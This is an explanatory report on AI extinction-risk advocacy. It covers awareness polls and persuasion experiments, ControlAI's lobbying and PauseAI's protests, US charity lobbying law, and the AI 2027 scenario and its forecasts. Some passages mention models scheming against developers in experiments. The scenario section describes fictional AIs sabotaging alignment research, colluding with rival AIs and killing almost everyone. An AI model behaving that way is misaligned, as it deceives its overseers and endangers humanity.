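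The Observatory suggests that the latest rise was caused by faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" of incidents that the media covered heavily. This is a reasonable guess, but MIRI's book and a great deal of other AI news also came out between the third and fourth surveys, and five numbers aren't enough to tell how much any of it contributed.

### Experiments with articles and videos

The first two figures in the series came from experiments on whether media coverage changes people's views. Participants listed three causes of extinction and estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction within a century. They then read one article or watched one video, and immediately answered the same questions again. The researchers counted people as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it higher.

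In the first round, 500 Americans and Dutch people each saw one of ten items. Barten (writing as Otto, 2023) reported in *Paper Summary* that awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item, and in 40% on average. The mean estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. A CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings was especially effective, which one reader attributed to Hawking's reputation. Another pointed out that most of the video is an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, and that an article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects.

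The second round, in April 2023, had 350 American participants, 50 for each of seven items. It added a question about how concerned people were, on a scale from 0 to 10. The Existential Risk Observatory reported these changes:

| Item | Participants more aware | Mean change in estimated probability | Mean change in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | about +8 points | +1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | +9 points | +1.5 |
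| CNBC | 48% | +9 points | +1.3 |
| *TIME*, by Yudkowsky | 48% | +11 points | +1.3 |
| *TIME*, by Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | 30–48% | about +4 points | +1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about +4 points | +0.9 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about +8 points | +0.7 |

The charity suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *TIME*, compared with just under 60% for Fox News. That may be right, but Yudkowsky's article raised the estimated probability almost three times as much as the one Barten co-wrote, though both appeared in *TIME*. The groups were also very small. The four-point difference between *The Economist* and CNN amounts to two people, and the sampling error on each figure is roughly 14 points.

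A bigger problem is that these experiments had no control group. A control group would have read about something else, such as gardening, and answered the same questions twice. Some of its members would probably have added AI to their list anyway, because the first set of questions had just asked them about extinction caused by AI. Others might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. There is therefore no way to know how much to subtract from the 40% or 48% for these effects.

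The immediate retest makes the results even harder to interpret. People were asked what might destroy humanity just after watching a video about AI doing so, so answering "AI" partly shows that they were paying attention. The experiments do show that people understood the message and mostly didn't reject it, since average concern rose for all seven items. But the increases were modest, and nobody checked whether they lasted a week.

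In his appeal to donors, Barten nonetheless described the results for the charity's own articles as a "conversion rate" of 34% to 50%, of which "about half remains over time". The estimate that half remains comes from earlier research by other people. The conversion rate comes from recruits who agreed to read an article for a study, whereas ordinary readers of *TIME* can stop at the headline. The charity had been more cautious when it estimated the effect of its Dutch op-eds, using a figure from the research literature that 15% to 20% of readers change their opinion.

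Other studies have also tested such messages. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used the same before-and-after method on 89 people at Soares's Harvard talk, so it has similar weaknesses. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, an Oxford master's dissertation, compared emotional appeals among 1,200 Americans. It found that fear and a credible message did most to make people see a risk, but persuading them that regulation would work seemed to matter even more for their support of it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) addressed a common objection to campaigns like the Observatory's, that they draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. It found that people who encountered doomsday warnings stayed alert to that harm.

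### Why other polls give much higher figures

Several larger polls in 2026 asked Americans about AI directly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut published a national poll the same month, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), using online panels that anyone can join and weighting the answers. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument,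 from late May and early June.

| Poll | What people had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | Name three possible causes of extinction | 34% named AI |
| Jain | Is AI likely to cause human extinction? | 27% said yes |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Labow | How fast is AI developing? | 64% said too fast |
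| AI Policy Institute | Should the most powerful AI have a guaranteed off switch? | 86% agreed |
| Jain | What are your two top issues? | 6% named AI |

People are more likely to cite AI as a possible cause of extinction when a survey lists it as an option. In Britain, 17% chose AI from a list in a 2023 YouGov survey, almost twice the 9% who named it unprompted in the Rethink Priorities survey. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the idea plausible only once someone mentions it, or may already believe it but fear looking silly, but it can't tell these explanations apart.

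Pollsters get high figures for almost every threat when they name each one separately. YouGov asked Americans how likely different causes were to wipe out humanity. Forty-four percent said AI was at least somewhat likely to do so, but 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. People who call a threat likely in such a poll aren't necessarily worried about it.

Small differences in wording also affect the answers. Quinnipiac asked about a future AI that "could potentially threaten" survival, which even a fairly relaxed person might find somewhat concerning. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, only 41% were concerned that a technology *will* end the human race. AI is a technology, so the second worry logically includes the first, but people's survey answers don't follow that logic.

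People can agree to an off switch without giving anything up, which helps explain the 86%. The AI Policy Institute also made people choose between policies, and their answers depended heavily on the alternative. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The public therefore seems to want rules, but a campaigner for a halt could accurately quote the 63% and an opponent the 21% from the same survey.

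People may think AI is developing too fast for reasons other than extinction, such as expecting to lose a job to it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The share who say AI is moving too fast has also been fairly steady. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) put it at 63% in February, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in September. Over roughly the same period the Observatory recorded its largest rise yet, so the two kinds of question seem to measure different things.

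### Which figures matter to politicians

Prompted polls are useful to politicians who are already considering a bill. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it, so a legislator who votes for such standards is unlikely to lose an election over them.

Whether anyone writes the bill depends more on what voters care about unprompted. Jain's 6% is the best measure of this, and it is very low. A quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't put it among their top two issues, and only about 2% both expected extinction and gave AI that priority. The poll predates most of the summer's incidents and the September warnings, so the share of voters who prioritize AI has probably grown, but it would have to grow a great deal to compete with the cost of living.

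The Observatory's figure falls somewhere in between. Respondents have to think of AI themselves, but only after someone has brought up extinction, which candidates for office rarely do. One reader of the December 2025 results thought the work of raising awareness was "just about accomplished", since a quarter of the public named AI. Otto was less satisfied and concluded that majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely. Jain's poll supports him, since people can hold the belief for a long time without acting on it.

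Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk more about harms closer to home, because warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action. Ortutay and Sanders give this view some support, reporting that data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, became a prominent issue in major races before the 2026 midterm elections. The disadvantage is that voters angry about data centres may get a law about data centres, which might do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control.

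## Pressing lawmakers: ControlAI's briefings and PauseAI's protests

Few voters rank AI among their main concerns, so most politicians have little reason to bring up extinction risk themselves. ControlAI, a British non-profit, meets politicians one at a time, explains the risk and asks them to sign a statement. PauseAI, a network of activist groups that want a halt to frontier AI development, is best known for street protests. By late 2026, more than 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement and about 1,000 people had joined PauseAI's largest march, but neither group had got a law passed.

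### What happens in a briefing

ControlAI began writing to British parliamentarians in late 2024, when it had no contacts among them. Its strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, is to inform everyone involved in making laws, ask each of them to take a public position, and keep contacting them. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes her first months as one of its policy advisers. She started by looking for politicians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, and unsolicited messages worked better than she had expected. She followed up relentlessly and reports that nobody was angry. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed over 70 people, split fairly evenly among MPs, members of the House of Lords, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

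A briefing takes about 45 minutes, usually with two ControlAI staff. They start by handing over the 2023 statement on extinction and explaining who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. They avoid opening with the claim that AI could kill everyone, because the politician would ask how, and a campaigner has little authority to answer. Politicians read down the list of signatures, and some remark that even Bill Gates is on it. Once the politicians want to know what worries the signatories, the staff explain that developers train AI systems without fully understanding them. They describe experiments in which models schemed against their developers, and point out that bridges, drugs and aircraft must meet safety standards before anyone uses them. García Martínez also brings opinion polls and newspaper cuttings, which politicians often ask to keep.

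She hears some objections repeatedly. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop anything dangerous. Others suspect technology executives of hyping their products. She answers that Hinton left Google to speak out and that some employees were prepared to give up millions of dollars in shares.

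The pitch relies heavily on authority, which is understandable given the audience. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small tasks, and few had staff with time to research it. This also makes it hard for them to check what she tells them. A politician may leave a briefing knowing that eminent people are worried, but still struggle to defend that concern to a technology company's lobbyist.

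### What the politicians sign, and who counts

ControlAI's four-sentence *Campaign Statement* for Britain notes that scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It praises specialised AI for science and medicine but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

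ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, but the statement doesn't mention one, so signing it doesn't imply support for a ban. The signatories agreed only that other people consider extinction a serious risk, which is a matter of record. Even so, the wording is stronger than ControlAI's early advisers thought any politician would accept.

According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of its website, it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany by August 2026. The British and American totals are:

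| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings | Over 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office | Over 100 members of Congress and staff |
| Public supporters | Over 125 | No figure given |
| Messages from constituents | Over 10,000 | Over 195,000 |

All of these counts come from ControlAI. The signatories' names are public, so anyone can check them, and one MP is listed twice. The number of briefings is harder to verify because MPs don't have to disclose their meetings. The American figure, from ControlAI's page on that work, also combines politicians with their staff. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an article by lgonza and a co-author, gives a breakdown from spring 2026: 18 members of Congress, plus staff at more than 90 congressional offices. That work took little more than one full-time employee about nine months.

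The share of British politicians who sign after a briefing has risen from one in three, in García Martínez's account, to about one in two, in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) by Andrea Miotti, the founder. People who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than those who ignore the emails, so the rate for parliament as a whole would be lower. If half of about 160 meetings produced a signature, roughly 80 supporters signed after a briefing, and the other 45 or so must have signed by email or in some other way.

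The article by lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians, with only about three full-time staff doing the work. Both writers disclose that they belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found. Their comparison is a little generous, because only about 46 of ControlAI's 125 supporters at the time were MPs, and 32 were from the devolved legislatures. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in about a year, though it had well-connected leaders and a cause that many MPs already favoured. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign got 412 MPs to sign a motion and won a climate change law within three and a half years.

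ControlAI's supporters have started to propose laws too. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, advised by ControlAI, tabled an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Such bills seldom become law without government support.

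Ministers decide which bills get that support, and they meet far more often with the industry than with ControlAI. In official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, who are easier to reach but can't do much alone.

### Messages from constituents

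ControlAI also has a website tool that helps people write to their representatives, and it invites the keenest to join local "Citizens Chapters". Many people write several times, so the message totals overstate how many take part. According to the impact report, 30,000 people have sent 160,000 messages, or about five each.

In Britain, over 10,000 emails led to an estimated five to ten signatures, so each signature took at least 1,000 emails. A briefing is a better way to get signatures, although emails may also make a politician readier to accept a meeting. Writing for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that representatives take contact very seriously when it is personal and takes effort. Sending an email through a campaign's website takes very little effort. Some volunteers do more, such as Alon Torres, who offers a kit for meeting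 legislators. The kit is made with material from ControlAI and PauseAI and includes a one-page card of common objections and replies.

### How much lawmakers know

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, divides policymakers by how far they have come:

- Level 0: aware that serious people think there is a big problem;
- Level 1: convinced of the existential risk;
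- Level 2: actively pushing for safety;
- Level 3: a champion, who pushes for it even alone or at some cost.

Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that tries to move policymakers up these levels, and he tells readers to discount his views accordingly. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums had not reached Level 0. A reader suggested a longer scale that separates private concern from public concern, and Segerie agreed. The distinction also applies to ControlAI's signatures, since people sometimes sign to be polite or keep quiet about what they believe.

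By his count, 40 current members of Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as people. He puts most of them at Level 0 or 1 and only about three at Level 3. He writes that the total has doubled roughly every 5.5 months since early 2023, when it was "a handful". That can't be right for the whole period, because growth from five members to 40 is only three doublings in more than three years, or about one a year.

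Public discussion is a low bar, because frightened lawmakers may still do nothing. At one hearing, Representative Dusty Johnson said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Senator Bernie Sanders, one of Segerie's champions, has gone further than discussion. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

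Segerie also cites a search of the 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, a consultation on governing AI. His team looked for exact terms and found "cyber" in 518 submissions, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader objected that people can describe a danger without using those words, had an AI model check every submission, and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie conceded that his search had been too narrow. He then reread the 64 submissions his own tool had flagged as being about AI pursuing its own goals, and found about nine that mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. He therefore stands by his claim that under 1% of submissions discuss existential risk explicitly.

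Both figures can be correct, because losing control of an AI system need not end in extinction. But neither measures what policymakers know, since most of the submissions came from organisations trying to influence them. Some of these organisations deliberately say less than they believe. Segerie describes a joint submission that named no specific risk, although most of the roughly ten groups behind it had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI. The groups hoped to get a hearing first and feared that officials would dismiss all of it if they disagreed with one risk. CeSIA declined to sign the letter. ControlAI's success in getting signatures is some evidence that the groups were too cautious, at least with British backbenchers.

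Segerie doubts that one meeting achieves much. He cites research finding that long doorstep conversations, among the most effective forms of persuasion measured, moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A minister's adviser with twenty other priorities is unlikely to be easier to persuade, so Segerie thinks several independent people need to deliver the same message repeatedly.

### PauseAI's protests

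PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants. One was Joseph Miller, who is now its director. He told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that support had grown steadily until September 2026 and then "suddenly" changed. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning of extinction, and newspapers were running many stories about AI agents hacking companies. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days.

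About 1,000 people, most of them young, marched from the BBC to Downing Street on 21 November, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that PauseAI called it its largest rally so far. The marchers wanted a moratorium on advanced AI until there were verifiable safety measures and democratic controls.

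PauseAI also has groups in the United States and Germany, and turnout is a problem elsewhere too. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Michael Trazzi, frustrated by a short PauseAI protest, wanted to do something harder to ignore, so he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices for a week. In March 2026 he organised a march in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race, which drew a couple of hundred people at most.

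Private persuasion has a better record of producing rules. Transformer credits people working inside governments with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump cancelled the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Insiders can get a rule adopted without many voters noticing, but those voters are then unlikely to defend it. Wiblin thinks politicians particularly fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about, and a public protest can put a warning on record.

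Protest has risks of its own. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence, and it forbids its members to break the law. Nonviolent disruption can help a cause. Researchers at Social Change Lab found that Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, which helped more moderate groups change policy. It is unclear whether this would work for AI, because the moderate groups don't agree on what to ask for.

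### Whether to build a coalition first

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of the field's approach. A small technical community warned about extinction before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. The field mostly treated millions of people's worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres as a distraction. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First argues that Congress will eventually address AI anyway, and that whichever groups have organised will shape the law. John Sherman, whose own main concern is extinction, thinks campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination".

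The writer Anton Leicht replies that a coalition like this would eventually stop campaigning about extinction. Popular demands such as a moratorium on data centres may also be poor policy. In his view, the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run popular movement could damage both.

The link to violence is speculative, since nobody knows whether a broader movement would have stopped this attacker. The political argument is stronger, and campaigns in late 2026 offer some evidence for each side. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, for a London march on 5 December, listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but not extinction. That is roughly what Leicht predicted, although some marchers carried signs about stopping AI "before it stops us". Irreplaceable's *National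 Walkout to Freeze AI*, for an American protest in October, quoted a warning that AI could kill everyone and listed partners including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. A broad coalition can therefore keep extinction in its message. But many of these partners are on the left, and concern about extinction has already risen among American liberals while staying flat among conservatives.

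ControlAI has kept its demands narrow. In the US it describes itself as strictly non-partisan and refuses to support data-centre moratoriums, because they wouldn't prevent superintelligence. PauseAI US accepts anyone who agrees with its proposed solutions, whatever their reasons. This policy is probably the best answer to Leicht, because a nurse worried about her job and a researcher worried about extinction can both support a pause. The policy would stop working if the nurse's union won protection for her job and lost interest in the pause.

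### How much an American charity may lobby

American charities have to distinguish between informing lawmakers and lobbying them. Donations to charities are tax-deductible, and in return the law limits how much they can lobby and forbids them to support candidates. Broadly, a charity is lobbying when it tells legislators or their staff its view of specific legislation. It can explain to a senator how AI models deceive their testers without lobbying, but asking the senator to vote for the Sanders bill counts as lobbying. Asking the public to contact the senator about the bill also counts, and is called grassroots lobbying.

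By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, which is a vague standard. Since 1976 most charities have been able to choose a formula instead, the 501(h) test, named after a section of the tax code. It sets a limit based on what the charity spends on its mission in a year. For a charity that spends $8 million, slightly more than MIRI's budget, the calculation is:

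| Part of the spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $6.5 million | 5% | $325,000 |
| Total | | $550,000 |

The total is just under 7% of the budget. No charity may spend more than $1 million on lobbying, a limit it reaches when its overall spending is $17 million. Only a quarter of the allowance, here $137,500, may go to grassroots lobbying. A charity that goes over a limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that goes far over for several years can lose its tax exemption.

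The test measures spending, so lobbying by unpaid volunteers uses almost none of the allowance. Paying a few staff to brief Congress would also stay well within $550,000. Spending on national advertisements that tell people to demand a particular bill could easily exceed the grassroots limit.

Groups that want to do more can set up a separate 501(c)(4) organisation, which may lobby without limit for its cause and do some election work. The Center for AI Safety, for example, has an Action Fund for this purpose. The charity can still fund its research and education with tax-deductible gifts, provided the two keep separate accounts and the charity doesn't secretly pay for the lobbying. But donors to the lobbying arm get no deduction, and private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying without paying a heavy tax.

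## Writing scenarios: AI 2027 and AI 2040

Politicians who hear that AI could cause extinction tend to ask how. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group, answers by writing scenarios, detailed accounts of one way the future could unfold. AI 2027 (April 2025) describes a race between AI companies that, in one version, ends with almost everyone dead by 2030. AI 2040: Plan A (July 2026) describes how governments could prevent this. Actual AI progress lagged behind the first scenario in 2025, but by November 2026 it seemed to be ahead of it on one important measure.

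### How the group wrote AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, wrote an earlier scenario alone in August 2021. He got many things wrong, but he foresaw AI models that reason in writing, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT. OpenAI hired him in 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he could say little in public while he worked there, and the sequel he had promised appeared only after he left in 2024.

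That sequel took more than a year. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland recalls writing a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI researcher, joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on computing power and security. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

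Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025) in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing one period at a time until they reached an ending, without aiming for a particular one. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They explain that they also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played crises) and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of AI policy experts and dozens of technical experts.

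The AI 2027 team published five forecasts alongside the story, covering computing power, security, the arrival of powerful AI, the speed of progress after that, and the goals an AI might develop. The forecasts shaped the story to different degrees. The computing power forecast was ready early, and the team used it more or less directly. For the AI's goals, the team listed several hypotheses and put the most likely one into the story. But the forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive came late, when moving the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland says these forecasts mainly explain the team's reasoning. So the dates in AI 2027 didn't come from a forecasting model, although a reader of the website could easily think they did.

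Lifland and his coauthors tried to make the main events the ones they thought most likely and accepted that many details would be wrong. Lifland remembers giving the specific goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They also tried not to make the future too uneventful. If a startling event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will always leave it out, but the chance of at least one such event in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. Lifland thinks they probably should have included more surprises.

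### The story and its two endings

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company slightly ahead of its competitors. Until the end of 2026, its AI systems mostly get better at programming, which speeds up the company's research. In early 2027, when the systems are close to writing all of OpenBrain's code, China steals the leading model, reducing America's comfortable lead to a narrow one.

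An "intelligence explosion" follows. OpenBrain's AIs do research that produces better AIs, which do the research faster, and within about a year the company has a superintelligence. But the AIs have developed goals of their own. Staff notice that a system called Agent-4 seems to be sabotaging alignment research, and one employee resigns and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives then votes on whether to slow down, knowing that China is only months behind.

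In one ending, which the authors consider more likely, the committee decides to carry on. The AIs design successors that share their goals. These successors spread through the company and the government because anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. In 2028, robots start building more robots. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate what looks like a peace deal, but it serves only the AIs, and in 2030 they release a biological weapon that kills almost everyone. Lifland considers the weapon incidental. He thinks that once people have handed everything over to AIs with other goals, the AIs can wait until they no longer need anyone and then choose their method.

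In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design. Its next AIs turn out to share human goals, though the company isn't sure of this at the time. The authors wrote this ending second, partly to show what success might require and partly to avoid seeming certain of disaster.

AI 2027 acknowledges that its happier ending relies on luck. The team tried to write one in which solving alignment takes longer than two or three months, but couldn't make the politics believable, because China wouldn't wait. This is one of the more useful results of the exercise. Many people assume that a company would stop if its AI looked dangerous, but the team wanted to show that happening safely and couldn't find a convincing way to do it.

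### Why they chose 2027

The argument for a date as early as 2027 has two steps. The first is estimating when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's programming. METR, the testing charity, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When Lifland gave his interview, the record was about 14 hours, up from roughly two hours a year earlier, which is nearly three doublings.

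The authors extended this trend, but not necessarily at a constant rate. Lifland argues that an AI better than people at everything could complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. A quantity that merely doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite. If each doubling is easier than the last, though, it can. Say the first doubling takes an amount of progress d, and each later one takes a fraction r of the one before. The total for infinitely many doublings is

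d + rd + r²d + … = d / (1 − r).

With r = 0.9, the total is only 10d, so the horizon becomes infinite after the amount of progress that ten doublings would take at the original rate. With r = 0.99, the total is 100d, and the acceleration hardly matters for the near future. Progress here means growth in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, because progress per year could speed up or slow down.

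The forecast therefore depends heavily on r, whose value nobody knows. Lifland set it partly by asking how much harder it is to go from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks than from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones, and partly by checking the fit with past data. In the 2025 forecast, he gave 45% weight to accelerating growth, 45% to steady doubling and 10% to something slower. He says the method's two biggest limitations are the difficulty of choosing the curve and how much people disagree about the time horizon an AI would need to replace programmers.

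The second step, from automated programming to superintelligence, takes about a year in the story. AI 2027 predicts that AI researchers will improve AI quickly, although discoveries may get harder as the easy ones run out. It also treats the two steps as correlated, because if automating programming needs surprisingly little progress, the rest probably does too.

AI 2027 kept its date because the team thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode), although their medians, the dates by which they gave the forecast event a 50% chance, were later. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the project began but had slipped to 2028 by publication, and Lifland's was 2031. The team considered moving the story back a year but decided that it would be too much work for little benefit.

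The two can differ a lot when a forecast has a long tail. Imagine a forecaster who gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and spreads the remaining 45% over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total passes 50% only in 2029. The real forecasts have this shape, because powerful AI can't arrive much earlier than now but could arrive much later. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead gave these dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers:

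| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Journalists often missed the distinction between a forecast's most likely year and its median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others for comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with newer medians, which made a modest delay look like a retreat. The group concedes that it hadn't displayed its medians very prominently, and it had also put 2027 in the scenario's title.

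### How the predictions have fared

The advantage of so much detail is that people can check it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compares the scenario's first nine months with events. These are some of the results:

| Prediction for 2025 | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% | 74.5% |
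| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | by June | by October |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, they concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario's rapid takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, reaching that point would take 32 months. The takeoff would then begin in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029.

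The figure depends partly on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging them individually gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the group averaged by category instead, which gave a lower figure. An error by the group also affects the result. Progress was running at 66% of the expected pace when measured against a time-horizon graph published with AI 2027, but that graph was wrong. Measured against a typical path from the actual forecasting model, the figure was 104%.

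The AI Futures Project judged most of AI 2027's non-numerical predictions to be on schedule, including AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but were unreliable in use. Some of these predictions deserve little credit. A passage about how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when AI 2027 came out, as the project acknowledges in the longer copy of its grading (2026). AI 2027 was somewhat too optimistic about SWE-bench, a programming test, but so were other forecasters. In a survey analysed by the research organisation Epoch AI with the AI Futures Project and another group, people expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the best was 81%.

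The authors changed their forecasts repeatedly. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for when AI would match top experts at virtually all mental work had moved back to December 2030, and Lifland's to January 2035. Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved both dates about a year and a half earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, because programming agents had improved faster than they expected. In August they estimated that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

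Then, in November, METR published an investigation of progress inside Anthropic. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Scores on a set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI was speeding up progress by a factor of roughly 1.7.

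That put the real world five months ahead of AI 2027, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They all now thought that an AI able to replace the best human researchers at an AI company would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Others were revising their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, former head of AI safety at the US government's AI institute, thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, though many sceptics remained.

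The date in AI 2027's title therefore looks much more plausible than it did at the start of 2026. The forecasting model doesn't look better, because less than three months earlier it had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. The new forecast also relies on one report about one company. METR calls its 80% a guess, different assumptions about the tests give a speed-up anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and the public version omits the evidence that bigger training runs weren't responsible.

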